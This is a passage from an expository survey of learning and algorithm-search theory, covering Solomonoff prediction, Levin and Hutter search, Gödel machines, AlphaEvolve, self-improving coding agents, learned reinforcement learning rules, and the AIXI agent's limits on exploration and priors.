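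In the proof, the transformer's feedforward layer is fixed during training and already turns the average of two bits into their parity, so the network only has to learn which positions to combine. The theorem explains well why intermediate labels make the gradient informative, but it gives little evidence about whether an ordinary transformer would discover the pairing by itself.

*A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity* (2025) derives Malach's theorem from a more general principle, that efficiently computable functions break down into functions of a few variables each. It conjectures that written steps help because they expose these simpler functions to the learner. The steps come from people, programs or the model itself, for example when reinforcement learning rewards a language model for correct answers.

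### Learning from a record of the computation

The proofs for secret parities fix the length of the input. Papazov and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning Algorithms in the Limit*, ask what a learner needs in order to find an algorithm that is correct for inputs of every length. By Gold's standard, the learner must eventually settle on a correct program. They compare three kinds of data:

| What the learner observes | What it can learn in the limit |
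|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Not all computable functions, but all those within a known type of time limit, such as polynomial time |
| Inputs, outputs and a rough upper limit on the number of steps | Every computable function |
| Inputs, outputs and a full record of what a Turing machine reads, writes and does with its head | Every computable function |

Gold proved the result for inputs and outputs alone, using another diagonal argument. The learner cannot tell a slow program from one that will never finish. A time limit removes this problem because the learner can run each candidate program, smallest first, and reject any that takes too long or gives a wrong answer. A robot with a clock could get such a limit by timing how long a terminal takes to respond.

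A full record shows the symbols that the Turing machine reads and the actions it takes, and leaves out only its internal states. There are finitely many of these states, and the tape, which can grow without limit, is already in the record. The learner therefore only has to identify a finite machine from its sequences of symbols and actions.

Searching through candidates still takes far too long, because the time needed grows faster than exponentially with the size of the machine. Papazov and Flammarion also prove that, even with full records, no algorithm can calculate from a machine's size how much data will be enough to identify it. This holds even if the machine runs in time proportional to the length of its input. Consider a machine that takes an input of n symbols, runs some other program for n steps, and answers 1 if that program has stopped and 0 if not. A second machine does the same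 work but always answers 0. Their records are identical until the input is long enough for the program to stop, and because of the halting problem, no algorithm can work out in general how long that is.

Learning a function from records of its calculation can be much easier if the calculation is written down in a well-chosen way. Papazov and Flammarion prove that, for every function computable on all inputs, some Turing machine computes it in such a way that a simple, fast algorithm can learn the function from a moderate number of records of the machine's calculations.

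### Inputs longer than those in training

Training data cannot show whether a network has learned an algorithm that works for inputs of every length, as the example of sorting lists of up to twenty numbers showed. Some designs cannot learn such an algorithm at all. Malach's linear predictor, for example, has separate weights for each position in the text, so training on four-digit numbers gives it no weights for a fifth digit.

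*Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Grégoire Delétang and co-authors, 2022) trained several types of network on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. The tasks came from the theory of formal languages, which sorts problems by the memory an algorithm needs. Parity needs one bit, reversing a string can be done with a stack, and copying a string twice requires more flexible storage. Recurrent networks solved parity at the longer lengths, but transformers did little better than chance. On the tasks that need a growing memory, only networks with a built-in stack or tape generalised well, and even they failed on some tasks.

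A recurrent network applies the same operation at every position, so a solution that works for 40 bits tends to work for 500. A transformer has to combine information across positions and can fit short strings in ways that depend on their length. Qiao, Yu and colleagues' theorem about parity and fixed margins does not give the length at which a transformer must fail, so it cannot explain why the trained transformers already failed at a few hundred bits.

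Written steps can help here too. Papazov and Flammarion cite experiments from 2022 in which training or prompting language models with worked solutions improved their accuracy and helped them with longer problems. These experiments show that the models generalise over a certain range of lengths, but not that they have learned the algorithm.

### From memorising tasks to learning new ones

So far, the training program has done the learning and the network has ended up with one algorithm. Engineers can also train a network to learn new tasks itself. In this approach, called meta-learning, each training sequence is a small task, such as a few labelled pictures followed by one to label. Training changes the weights across many tasks. Within a task the weights stay fixed, so the network can improve only by using the examples in its memory. Researchers call this in-context learning.

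Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, studied when this works. They made many tasks from standard image datasets by randomly transforming the pixels and shuffling the labels, so that pictures of the same digit, for example, could have any label in a new task. A network can memorise the correct labels for a few tasks, but with enough tasks that becomes difficult, and the network does better if it works out the labels from the examples it has just seen.

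Some networks learned new tasks, some memorised the training tasks and some failed to train at all. The outcome depended on the size of the network, the number of tasks and the details of training. How well a network learned in context depended more on the size of its working memory than on its number of weights. Changing the mix of training tasks, for instance by making some more common, also helped. *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization* (2025) builds on this work with collections of smaller datasets from different fields, which make it easier to check that the test tasks are new.

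### Networks trained on random programs

The widest possible range of tasks would include predicting the output of every program. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024) ran random programs on universal Turing machines and trained networks to predict what the programs would output next. They hoped to train a network whose weights approximate Solomonoff's mixture.

Training a network to predict sequences can produce such a mixture without anyone calculating it. In the earlier mixture of three programs, half the sequences contain only ones, a quarter repeat 1, 0 and a quarter repeat 1, 0, 0. Among the training sequences that begin 1, 0, half continue with 1 and half with 0. The network minimises its average loss by giving each a probability of one half, which is also the mixture's prediction. The same reasoning holds for any collection of programs, so a perfectly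 trained network would behave like the weighted mixture of all the programs that produced its data.

Grau-Moya and colleagues conclude from their experiments that this kind of data is useful for meta-learning and can teach networks universal prediction strategies. These strategies cannot be fully universal, because the programs that generated the data had limits on length and running time, and because a trained network is itself a computable predictor, so the diagonal argument gives a sequence that it never learns. Young adds that an ideal learner would have to be uncertain about which universal machine produced the data. His hierarchical version of Solomonoff's method describes this ideal but, like the original, it is incomputable.

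Real training also stops short of the lowest possible loss. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculate how much extra prediction error this can cause. If the network's loss exceeds that of the exact mixture by η, the extra error, averaged over programs according to their weights in the training data, is at most proportional to η. For a single program with weight w, it can be as large as η/w, up to a constant factor.

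To show this, they take a program whose output begins with a sequence that has a very low probability q under the mixture. They alter the predictor so that after this beginning it guesses the next N bits at random. This adds at most qN to the average loss, because so few sequences begin this way. If q is one in a million and the network has an excess loss of 0.01 bits, N can be 10,000. The network would look almost perfect in an overall test, yet it could guess at random for 10,000 bits in a row on a completely regular sequence.

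Under Solomonoff's weights, the possible error therefore doubles with each additional bit of program length. The theorem concerns the worst predictor with a given average loss, and a network trained in the usual way may make smaller errors on rare programs. Still, it shows that a good average score on random programs doesn't guarantee good predictions for a rare one. Li and Teng also show that if the mix of tasks changes after training, but no task becomes more than C times as common, the total error is at most proportional to log C + Cη. They see this as a reason to add synthetic data for rare but important tasks. For example, making a task a thousand times more common in training, with the same excess loss, reduces the limit on its extra error by a factor of a thousand.

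## Programs that search for algorithms

A computer can look for an algorithm by generating programs and testing them, instead of training a network. In the early 1970s Leonid Levin found a way to do this that is, in one sense, as fast as any method can be, but it is far too slow to use. Current systems try only a tiny fraction of the possible programs, and they have found algorithms that nobody knew before.

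### Sharing time among all programs

Some problems have answers that are hard to find but easy to check. Finding the factors of 8,633 takes searching, but one multiplication confirms that 89 and 97 are correct. Levin's method works for every problem of this kind. *Universal Search* (2003), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, explains it using factoring. The method lists all programs, gives the first one half of the computing time, the second a quarter, the third an eighth and so on, and stops when one of them outputs a factor.

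Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes a version in which the programs take turns, running one step per turn, in the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4 and so on. Suppose program 3 factors a certain number in 1,000 steps, including the check. It gets every eighth step, so the search ends after about 8,000 steps, or sooner if another program succeeds first. For a larger number, program 3 may need a billion steps, and the search needs at most about eight billion. The factor of eight is the same for every number, and nobody has to know in advance that program 3 is fast.

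Levin's own version divides the time by program length. A program of l bits gets a share of 2^(−l), much like its weight in Solomonoff's mixture. If it finds and checks the answer in T steps, then

search time ≤ 2^l × T.

This holds for every program on the list, including the fastest, so the search is optimal up to a constant factor, but that factor can be enormous. For a 100-bit program, about the length of a dozen typed characters, it is 2^100, or about 10^30. If that program runs in a millionth of a second, the search could take 40 quadrillion years. The factor reaches 10^1000 for a program of just over 400 bytes, and Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, puts the typical factor far above that.

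In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, Levin recalls that his teacher Andrei Kolmogorov was unimpressed by this kind of optimality and found it too abstract. Levin doubts that the constant has to be huge. It depends on the programming language, because each unnecessary bit in a program's encoding doubles the search time. The search would be much faster in a language that expresses useful ideas very briefly.

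Earlier solutions can have the same effect. Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* stores each program that solved a task and spends half its time on programs that build on stored ones. It learned to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 30 disks, whose shortest solution has more than a billion moves. Reusing earlier work made the search about 1,000 times faster, which is the same speedup as shortening the program it had to find by ten bits.

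### Proofs instead of checks

Levin's search has to check every answer it generates, so it is of little use if checking takes as long as solving. Hutter's algorithm looks for a proof that a program is correct on all inputs, after which its answers need no checking. The user supplies a formal description of the problem, such as a slow program that solves it. Three processes then run side by side:

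1. One process, with 10% of the time, goes through all possible proofs. Whenever a proof establishes that some program p solves the problem within t(x) steps on every input x, it adds p and its time limit t to a list.
2. Another process, also with 10%, calculates these time limits for the current input and keeps track of the lowest.
3. The remaining 80% goes to running the program with the lowest limit so far, first for 1 step, then from the beginning for 2 steps, then 4, 8 and so on, until one finishes.

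Hutter proves that for any program p with such a proof,

total time ≤ 5 × t(x) + d × (time to calculate t(x)) + c,

where d and c do not depend on the input. Levin's huge multiplier has become a 5, as long as the time limit is easy to calculate. If there is a much faster way to multiply large matrices than anyone has discovered, and a proof that it works, Hutter's algorithm will multiply sufficiently large matrices almost as fast.

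The extra running time is now in the constant c, which covers the search for the proof and doubles with each additional bit of the proof's length. For a proof of 1,000 bits, about two lines of text, c is more than 10^300 steps. Hutter calls these constants "tremendous". The algorithm can keep its list for later inputs, so the search would only have to be done once, but no one could complete that many steps.

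The restriction to provable programs is essential. Manuel Blum proved in the 1960s that some problems have no fastest algorithm, because for every program that solves them there is a much faster one. Hutter's algorithm avoids this difficulty by ignoring programs without a proof. Peter van Emde Boas pointed out that the proof system it uses cannot prove Hutter's algorithm correct, since such a proof would establish the system's own consistency, which Gödel showed is impossible.

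### A machine that rewrites itself

The search procedures of Levin and Hutter never change, so they never get rid of their large constants. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its own software, including the part that searches for proofs. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a proof searcher, and axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, what is known about its environment and a utility function, which might be the total reward it can expect over its lifetime. It makes a change only after proving that

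utility of changing now > utility of continuing to search for other changes.

The right-hand side already accounts for every better change the machine might find later. Schmidhuber concludes that any change the machine makes is globally optimal relative to its axioms and utility function, if the axioms are consistent.

Some of these proofs may be short. Suppose the machine begins with a very long set-up phase, but could collect rewards immediately by pressing a lever repeatedly. A few simple axioms are then enough to prove that it should stop the set-up and press the lever. Most practical improvements have no such proof, because whether a new learning rule will work better depends on data that nobody has described with axioms. The first proof search also uses a form of Levin's method, so the large constants remain until the machine proves that it should replace that search with a faster one.

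Schmidhuber argues that if there is no proof that a change is useful, "humans cannot do much either". This is unconvincing, because engineers routinely improve software by trying changes and measuring the results.

### What no checker can confirm

Rice's theorem, which Majumdar invoked against certifying general intelligence, implies that no checker can tell for every program whether it meets a given non-trivial specification. A sorting example shows why. Any program q can be used to build a new program that, given a list of n numbers, first runs q for n steps. It then returns the list in ascending order if q is still running, and in descending order if q has stopped.

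The new program sorts every list correctly only if q never stops. A checker that could tell correct sorting programs from incorrect ones would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Tests cannot replace such a checker, because if q stops after exactly a billion steps, the new program passes every test on lists of fewer than a billion numbers.

Searching for proofs cannot identify every correct program either. If every correct sorting program had a proof of its correctness, one could find out whether q stops by running q while searching for a proof that the new program is correct, since eventually either q would stop or the search would find a proof. No method can do this for every q, so any reliable proof system leaves some correct programs without a proof, and Hutter's algorithm and the Gödel machine can never use those programs.

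Schmidhuber replies that a real machine encounters only a limited number of events in its lifetime. This is a good answer for small problems. A program that sorts three numbers by comparing them has to handle only 13 arrangements, including ties, so a computer can test them all. But a program that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, too many to test. People who search for algorithms therefore choose problems where they can prove a program correct or check it with a manageable set of tests.

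### Three early systems

Google DeepMind built a series of systems that search for algorithms. Each needs an evaluator, a program that scores candidate solutions.

| System | What it searches | What the evaluator measures | Example of a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor (2022) | Ways to multiply matrices | Correctness and number of multiplications | 47 multiplications instead of 49 for 4×4 matrices, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0 |
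| AlphaDev (2023) | Sequences of processor instructions | Correctness on test inputs, and speed | 17 instructions instead of 18 for sorting three numbers |
| FunSearch (2023) | Short functions written by a language model | Size of the mathematical object that the function builds | 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, up from 496 |

AlphaTensor and AlphaDev treat the search for algorithms as a game and use reinforcement learning to play it. In AlphaDev's game, described in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, the player sees the program written so far and the contents of memory after running it on the test inputs. Each move adds one instruction. The reward depends on how many outputs are correct and how fast the program runs, so an incomplete program can earn some reward.

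FunSearch replaced the game with a language model that rewrites promising functions. The model was trained on a great deal of human-written code, so most of what it writes at least resembles a sensible program.

### AlphaEvolve and its successors

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to longer programs. A person writes a first program, an evaluator and instructions for the task. Language models then propose changes to programs in a database (*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, 2026). The evaluator runs and ranks the new programs, and only correct ones with high scores enter the database. The system also keeps a variety of programs, since a mediocre one may lead to a better one later.

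Its best-known result, reported in the *AlphaEvolve* white paper, is a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method needs 64. Volker Strassen's 1969 method, which multiplies 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, needs 49 when applied at two levels. Larger matrices can be multiplied by applying this 4×4 method to blocks within blocks. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, using 48 instead of 49 at each level saves about 12% of the multiplications. The white paper reports better algorithms for 14 matrix sizes in all, including 4×4.

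According to Google DeepMind (2025), AlphaEvolve started from a minimal code skeleton and designed much of a gradient-based optimisation program over 15 successive changes to the code. That program then found the new algorithms, including the one with 48 multiplications. Ordinary algebra can confirm that a proposed set of multiplications gives the right product for all matrices, so Rice's theorem is no obstacle here.

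The same system has worked on different kinds of problems. Báo Gia Lai's *AlphaEvolve của Google DeepMind vừa phá 5 kỷ lục về số Ramsey* reports that the system raised the lower bounds of five Ramsey numbers by one each. The Ramsey number R(3,13), for example, is the smallest number of guests that guarantees a party includes either three people who all know each other or thirteen who are all strangers to each other. Raising its lower bound from 60 to 61 means finding a party of 60 with neither group. A computer can check such a party, but this kind of evaluator could not show that every party of 61 includes one of the two groups.

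People still do much of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and scores that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They often discovered what they had failed to specify only when they saw the first results.

Other groups have built open versions of AlphaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its system matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems. The method therefore does not depend on one company's models.

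Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush (2026), in *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification*, used teams of AI agents to improve quantum algorithms for modelling fusion energy, chemistry and enzymes. Radar Digital's *Google uses AI to optimize quantum algorithms by up to 290 times* (2026) reports that the agents also proved their algorithms correct in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Language models propose both the algorithm and the proof, which takes far less time than the blind search for proofs in Hutter's algorithm but does not guarantee success.

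Results are much less reliable when another language model does the checking. In December 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind tested Aletheia, a system in which one AI component proposes a solution, another looks for errors and a third corrects them, on 700 open mathematical problems. Only 6.5% of the answers that experts could clearly judge were useful, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't*. These problems may have been harder than those given to AlphaEvolve, so the difference in results may not be due to the evaluator alone. The result is still consistent with the view in Google Research's *AI as a research partner* that mathematical discovery by AI needs either a proof that a computer can check or an expert who confirms the result.

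### Self-improvement by testing

The *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaces Schmidhuber's requirement of proof with tests. It consists of coding agents, programs that use a language model to write and edit software. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive and has it modify its own code. It then tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it still works. The archive also keeps agents that are not the best, because their features may become useful after later changes.

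On SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, the score rose from 20% to 50%. One run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000. The changes included better tools for editing files. The weights of the underlying language model stayed the same, and the system could not change the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. It therefore improved how a capable model was used, which is much less than the complete self-revision Schmidhuber had in mind.

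Unlike the proofs a Gödel machine requires, testing doesn't account for a change's effect on all later changes. A test score measures only how well an agent performs now, and a good agent may produce poor descendants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that rates an agent by the performance of all its descendants. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes another, Hyperagents, in which the procedure for making changes can itself be changed.

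### A learned rule for reinforcement learning

An algorithm that learns can also be the object of a search. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, an article in *Nature*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to do the job of a reinforcement learning algorithm. Normally researchers write the rule that determines how an agent's weights change after it has acted and received rewards. Here a second network, the meta-network, takes over that role:

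1. Many agents play different games. Each agent's network outputs a policy and also some extra numbers that have no assigned meaning.
2. The meta-network receives a short stretch of play, including the rewards, and outputs targets for the policy and for the extra numbers.
3. Gradient descent moves each agent's outputs towards these targets.
4. The system measures how much reward the updated agents get and calculates how to change the meta-network so that they would get more.

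The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first the agents learn nothing from its targets. By the end of its training, agents learn to use the extra numbers to predict coming events such as large rewards. The meta-network then stays fixed and can train new agents from scratch on other games, so only the training method carries over.

The first rule, Disco57, was discovered using 57 Atari games. *Paper Notes: Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the article, reports an average score of 13.86 on those games, excluding the highest and lowest quarters of the results, where 0 is random play and 1 is the level of a human tester. That was better than any published rule designed by people. Outside those 57 games, Disco57 beat existing methods on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and reached third place on the leaderboard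 of a 2021 competition in the dungeon game NetHack.

A second rule, Disco103, came from 103 environments, including the Atari games and ProcGen. It did about as well as the first rule on Atari and better on every other benchmark in the comparison. It also reached human level on Crafter, a survival game that was not among those environments. More varied experience produced a more widely useful rule, although the second run also used more computing power. It took 60 hours on 2,048 of Google's TPU processor cores, compared with 64 hours on 1,024 for the first.

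An independent test under very different conditions gave mixed results. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) compared small agents trained with Disco103 to agents trained with DQN, a hand-designed method that DeepMind researchers published in *Nature* in 2015. Each agent had four million steps and, in the Atari games, received the contents of the console's memory instead of the picture.

| Game | Disco103 | DQN |
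|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 441 | 389 |

Higher scores are better. DQN won four of the six games, including Acrobot and LunarLander, the two not used to discover Disco103. With only five agents per game and widely varying scores, some of these differences may be due to chance. The agents were also much smaller than those DeepMind developed the rule for, and had far less time to learn. The test suggests that a rule discovered with large networks and long training may lose its advantage in other settings, but it does not contradict the *Nature* results.

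Gaspard also tested whether a useful rule can be learned without games designed by people. He trained a new meta-network on sixteen games whose rules and rewards came from random neural networks. After about 225 million steps, the new rule did better than its untrained version on all 26 test games, including the six above, but worse than DQN on those six. Gaspard had selected the sixteen training games partly because a variant of DQN could learn them. The results suggest that random games can supply some of the necessary experience, but this experiment used less than a hundredth of the steps used for Disco57.

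### Whether such systems could find any algorithm

All these systems start with a bias that makes some programs easier to find than others. Schmidhuber's analysis of search shows that if a solution has probability P under the searcher's initial bias and takes t steps to run and test, a well-organised search needs roughly t/P steps. For a 100-bit program, Levin's bias gives P = 2^(−100), so the search needs about 10^30 tests. If a language model writes the same program once in a million attempts, the search needs only about a million. But an algorithm that looks nothing like the model's training data may be harder to find this way than by Levin's method.

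The evaluator also helps if it rewards partial progress. Suppose that each of the 15 changes that led to AlphaEvolve's matrix result had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being guessed. Guessing all of them at once would take about 10^45 attempts, but if the evaluator recognises each improvement, about 15,000 are enough. For a good cipher, however, a key with one wrong bit scores no better than a random key, so the search gets no guidance. The systems' successes therefore show that many useful algorithms can be reached by small, measurable improvements from a good starting point, but they are not evidence that every algorithm can be reached this way.

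One reply is that human inventors are in the same position. Mathematicians rely on proofs and engineers on tests, and both start with a brain shaped by evolution and years of education. People don't find cipher keys by intuition either. On the starting bias, Levin points out that human brains evolved for "jumping in trees", yet people have proved Fermat's last theorem. He thinks people must therefore have efficient and fairly universal methods of guessing built in, but he admits that this is only a feeling and leaves open whether the constant in an optimal search can be small.

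The reply is right that people, like machines, need a bias and an evaluator. But in the experiments described here, people chose the problems and decided how to score the answers. Even a Gödel machine, which can rewrite all its software, may replace its utility function only if the change scores as an improvement under the old one, so its designers have to supply the first utility function.

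## Why acting is harder than predicting

A predictor that predicts the wrong bit sees the right one immediately, but an agent never sees what a different action would have led to. Theorists have extended Solomonoff's mixture from predicting to acting, but most of its guarantees no longer hold.

### AIXI

In 2000 Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, combined Solomonoff's mixture with planning to define an ideal agent, AIXI. At each step the agent takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An environment ν gives the probability of each percept, based on all the actions and percepts so far. AIXI uses a weighted mixture of all the environments that a program can describe:

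ξ(percepts | actions) = Σ_ν w(ν) ν(percepts | actions).

Here w(ν) is the weight of environment ν before any experience, usually 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of its program. The other factor is the probability that ν assigns to the percepts, given the agent's actions. As in prediction, environments that predict badly lose weight.

The value of a policy π in an environment is its expected future reward, with later rewards counting less:

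V(π, ν) = (1/Γ) × expected value of (γ₁r₁ + γ₂r₂ + γ₃r₃ + …).

The reward at step k is r_k and its discount weight is γ_k. Dividing by Γ, the sum of all the weights, keeps the value between 0 and 1. Geometric discounting multiplies the weight by the same factor at each step. With a factor of 0.95, a reward of 0.7 ten steps away counts as about 0.42. AIXI is the policy π with the highest V(π, ξ). To choose an action, it considers every percept that might follow, its own best response to each, and so on into the future.

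In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter describes AIXI as a theory or formal definition more than an algorithm, because no program can compute its choices exactly. A version with limits on time and program length is computable, but its running time grows exponentially. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to goals other than a sum of rewards. It requires the goal to be continuous so that an optimal policy exists. Roughly, this means that two histories that agree for long enough get nearly the same score. The difficulties below remain, because discounted reward is one of the goals allowed.

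### The Legg–Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for the intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ_{μ ∈ E} 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total undiscounted reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight. Legg and Hutter avoid discounting because it limits how far ahead the agent plans. A discount factor of 0.95 limits planning to about 20 steps, and for any such limit, some task requires looking further ahead.

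IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score, since chess is only one environment and a fairly complex one. A simple program scores higher by recording which actions have led to reward after each observation and acting at random a tenth of the time. AIXI has the highest possible score, but only because the measure averages over environments using the same weights as AIXI.

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that the measure is computable only in the limit, so it is hard to turn into a practical test. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also regards this as the main problem, but takes the existing approximations as a sign that the score can rise steadily with more computing power and data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports a definition based on decisions in many environments, but objects to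 the measure's weights because it rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses.

Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the most intelligent choice may turn out badly. In one of their examples, a man lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" A player who answers "Yes" gets the note. By the 13th round any intelligent player will answer "Yes", but in that round the man shoots anyone who does. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might answer "No" and survive.

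### Two doors

Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors that look the same. In environment A, the left door leads to a reward of 1 at every step for ever, and the right door leads to 0. In environment B, the doors are swapped. An agent that chooses the left door with probability p has a value of p in A and 1 − p in B. The two values always add up to 1, so no policy has a value above 1/2 in both environments. AIXI takes whichever door its initial weights favour.

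The corresponding prediction problem is easy. If a sequence is either all ones or all zeros, a predictor makes at most one mistake, because the first symbol determines the rest. The agent can also identify its environment after one step, but it can no longer use that information.

Hassabis claims that a general architecture can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. That claim therefore does not extend to acting well in every computable environment. More time and memory would not help the agent choose the right door. The data that would identify it arrive only after the choice, so the agent needs a second chance or information from another source.

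### A lock with thirty steps

Learning to act can also be hard when no mistake is permanent. Suppose a lock requires thirty presses, each of button 0 or button 1, and gives a reward only if all thirty are right. After a wrong sequence, it resets without showing which presses were wrong. There are 2^30 possible sequences, or about 1.07 billion. If all are equally likely, an agent that never repeats a sequence needs about 537 million attempts on average, which takes 17 years at one attempt per second. With sixty presses, it takes about 18 billion years.

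No strategy can do better on average, because each failure rules out only one sequence. A preference for short programs helps if the right sequence is simple, such as thirty zeros. More feedback helps whether or not the sequence is simple. If a light comes on after each correct press, the agent needs at most 31 attempts, and if it has watched somebody open the lock, it needs only one.

### Optimality in the long run

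No agent can do well from the start in every environment, so theorists have asked whether one can do so eventually. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) compares an agent's value after a history h, V(h), with the highest value any policy could have after h, V*(h). An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if V*(h) − V(h) approaches zero in every environment of a given class, and weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this difference over time does. A weakly asymptotically optimal agent can therefore keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as they become rare enough.

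Neither standard penalises an agent for entering a trap. Once it is trapped, no policy could get more reward, so the agent counts as optimal. Lattimore and Hutter think this flaw is probably unavoidable if some mistakes are permanent.

Their theorems concern all deterministic computable environments. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) later proved, in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, that an agent that acts partly at random can be strongly optimal, even in environments that involve chance.

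| Standard | Agent | Discounting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Deterministic | Any computable discounting | Impossible |
| Strong | Partly random | Horizon stays bounded | Possible |
| Weak | Deterministic and computable | Any | Impossible |
| Weak | Incomputable | Geometric | Possible |
| Weak | Deterministic, even if incomputable | Weight of step k is 1/(k(k + 1)) | Impossible |

The proof that no deterministic agent can be strongly optimal uses two environments. In the first, pulling a lever up always gives a reward of 1/2 and pulling it down gives nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99, pulling down 29 times in a row lowers the agent's value by about a quarter, so a strongly optimal agent must stop doing this after some step T. The second environment is identical up to step T, but afterwards 29 pulls down in a row unlock a reward of 1 for every further pull down. The agent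 never makes those 29 pulls, so its value is at most 1/2, when about 3/4 is possible.

An agent that acts partly at random can avoid this problem. If it explores with probability 1/t at step t, it explores only about 14 times on average in the first million steps, but it never stops for good. The probability that exploration does harm at any particular step shrinks towards zero. Cohen and colleagues' agent, Inq, is more likely to explore when it expects the results to change its beliefs about which environment it is in. Because its initial uncertainty is finite, it has only a finite amount to learn, and its exploration gradually fades.

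A diagonal argument shows that no computable deterministic agent can be even weakly optimal. The environment can run the agent's program and give a reward of 1 for any action except the one the agent will choose. As in prediction, this is a problem mainly if the environment works against the agent. Lattimore and Hutter add that if the environment is itself a learning agent, the two could enter an endless race in complexity.

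The incomputable agent that achieves weak optimality goes through a list of all deterministic computable environments and acts as if it were in the first one that fits its history. Occasionally it acts at random, in bursts that slowly get longer but take up a shrinking share of its time. Geometric discounting makes all but a fixed number of future steps nearly irrelevant, so the bursts eventually become long enough to cover the steps that matter.

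With weights of 1/(k(k + 1)), an agent at step t gives half of its remaining weight to the next t steps. To discover every lock that matters to it, it would have to keep exploring for periods as long as its whole past, which would lose too much reward. Legg and Hutter had found a very similar kind of discounting attractive for universal agents, because it lets them look further ahead as they get older.

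### Why AIXI stops exploring

Hutter conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal, but in 2010 Laurent Orseau proved that it is not. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) illustrates the reason with a small example. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other either gives 0 forever, or gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to the second action always giving 0 and 1/4 to it giving 1 from the start, and divides the rest among later starting points. Its discount factor is 0.9.

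Trying the uncertain action once at the start, and giving it up if it fails, has a value of

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875,

which is better than the 0.5 from always playing safe. Suppose the agent tries again at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the action will ever pay is now only 1/103, so another attempt is worth at most about 0.455. The agent never tries it again. If the action starts to pay at step 1,000, the agent will get half the possible reward for ever.

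Given its beliefs, the agent is right to stop exploring. It still learns to predict the results of its own policy correctly, but not the results of actions it no longer takes.

### Priors that make AIXI behave badly

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that the prior, or initial weights, can matter far more for AIXI than for Solomonoff prediction. For any computable policy π, universal mixture ξ and ε > 0, there is another universal mixture for which AIXI follows π as long as π's value in ξ stays above ε.

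To construct it, they add an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π but gives zero reward for ever after any other action. The new mixture is

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

While the agent obeys π, both parts make the same predictions, so no evidence can change their relative weights. If it disobeys, only the part from ξ can give any reward, so the value of disobeying is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. With ε = 0.1, this value is at most 0.091, so the agent obeys any policy worth more than 0.1.

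For example, π might guess every third bit of a sequence correctly and get the others wrong. AIXI with this prior would do worse than tossing a coin. It could work out the correct bits from its rewards, but it would expect to lose all future reward if it guessed them. That expectation has no effect on an agent that cares only about the next reward, and such an agent learns to predict well.

The same construction makes the Legg–Hutter measure depend on the choice of universal computer. For some choices, an agent that does nothing scores almost the maximum. An AIXI built for one computer can score almost the minimum when the measure uses another. In his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike also constructs a prior that prevents AIXI's computable version from taking any action.

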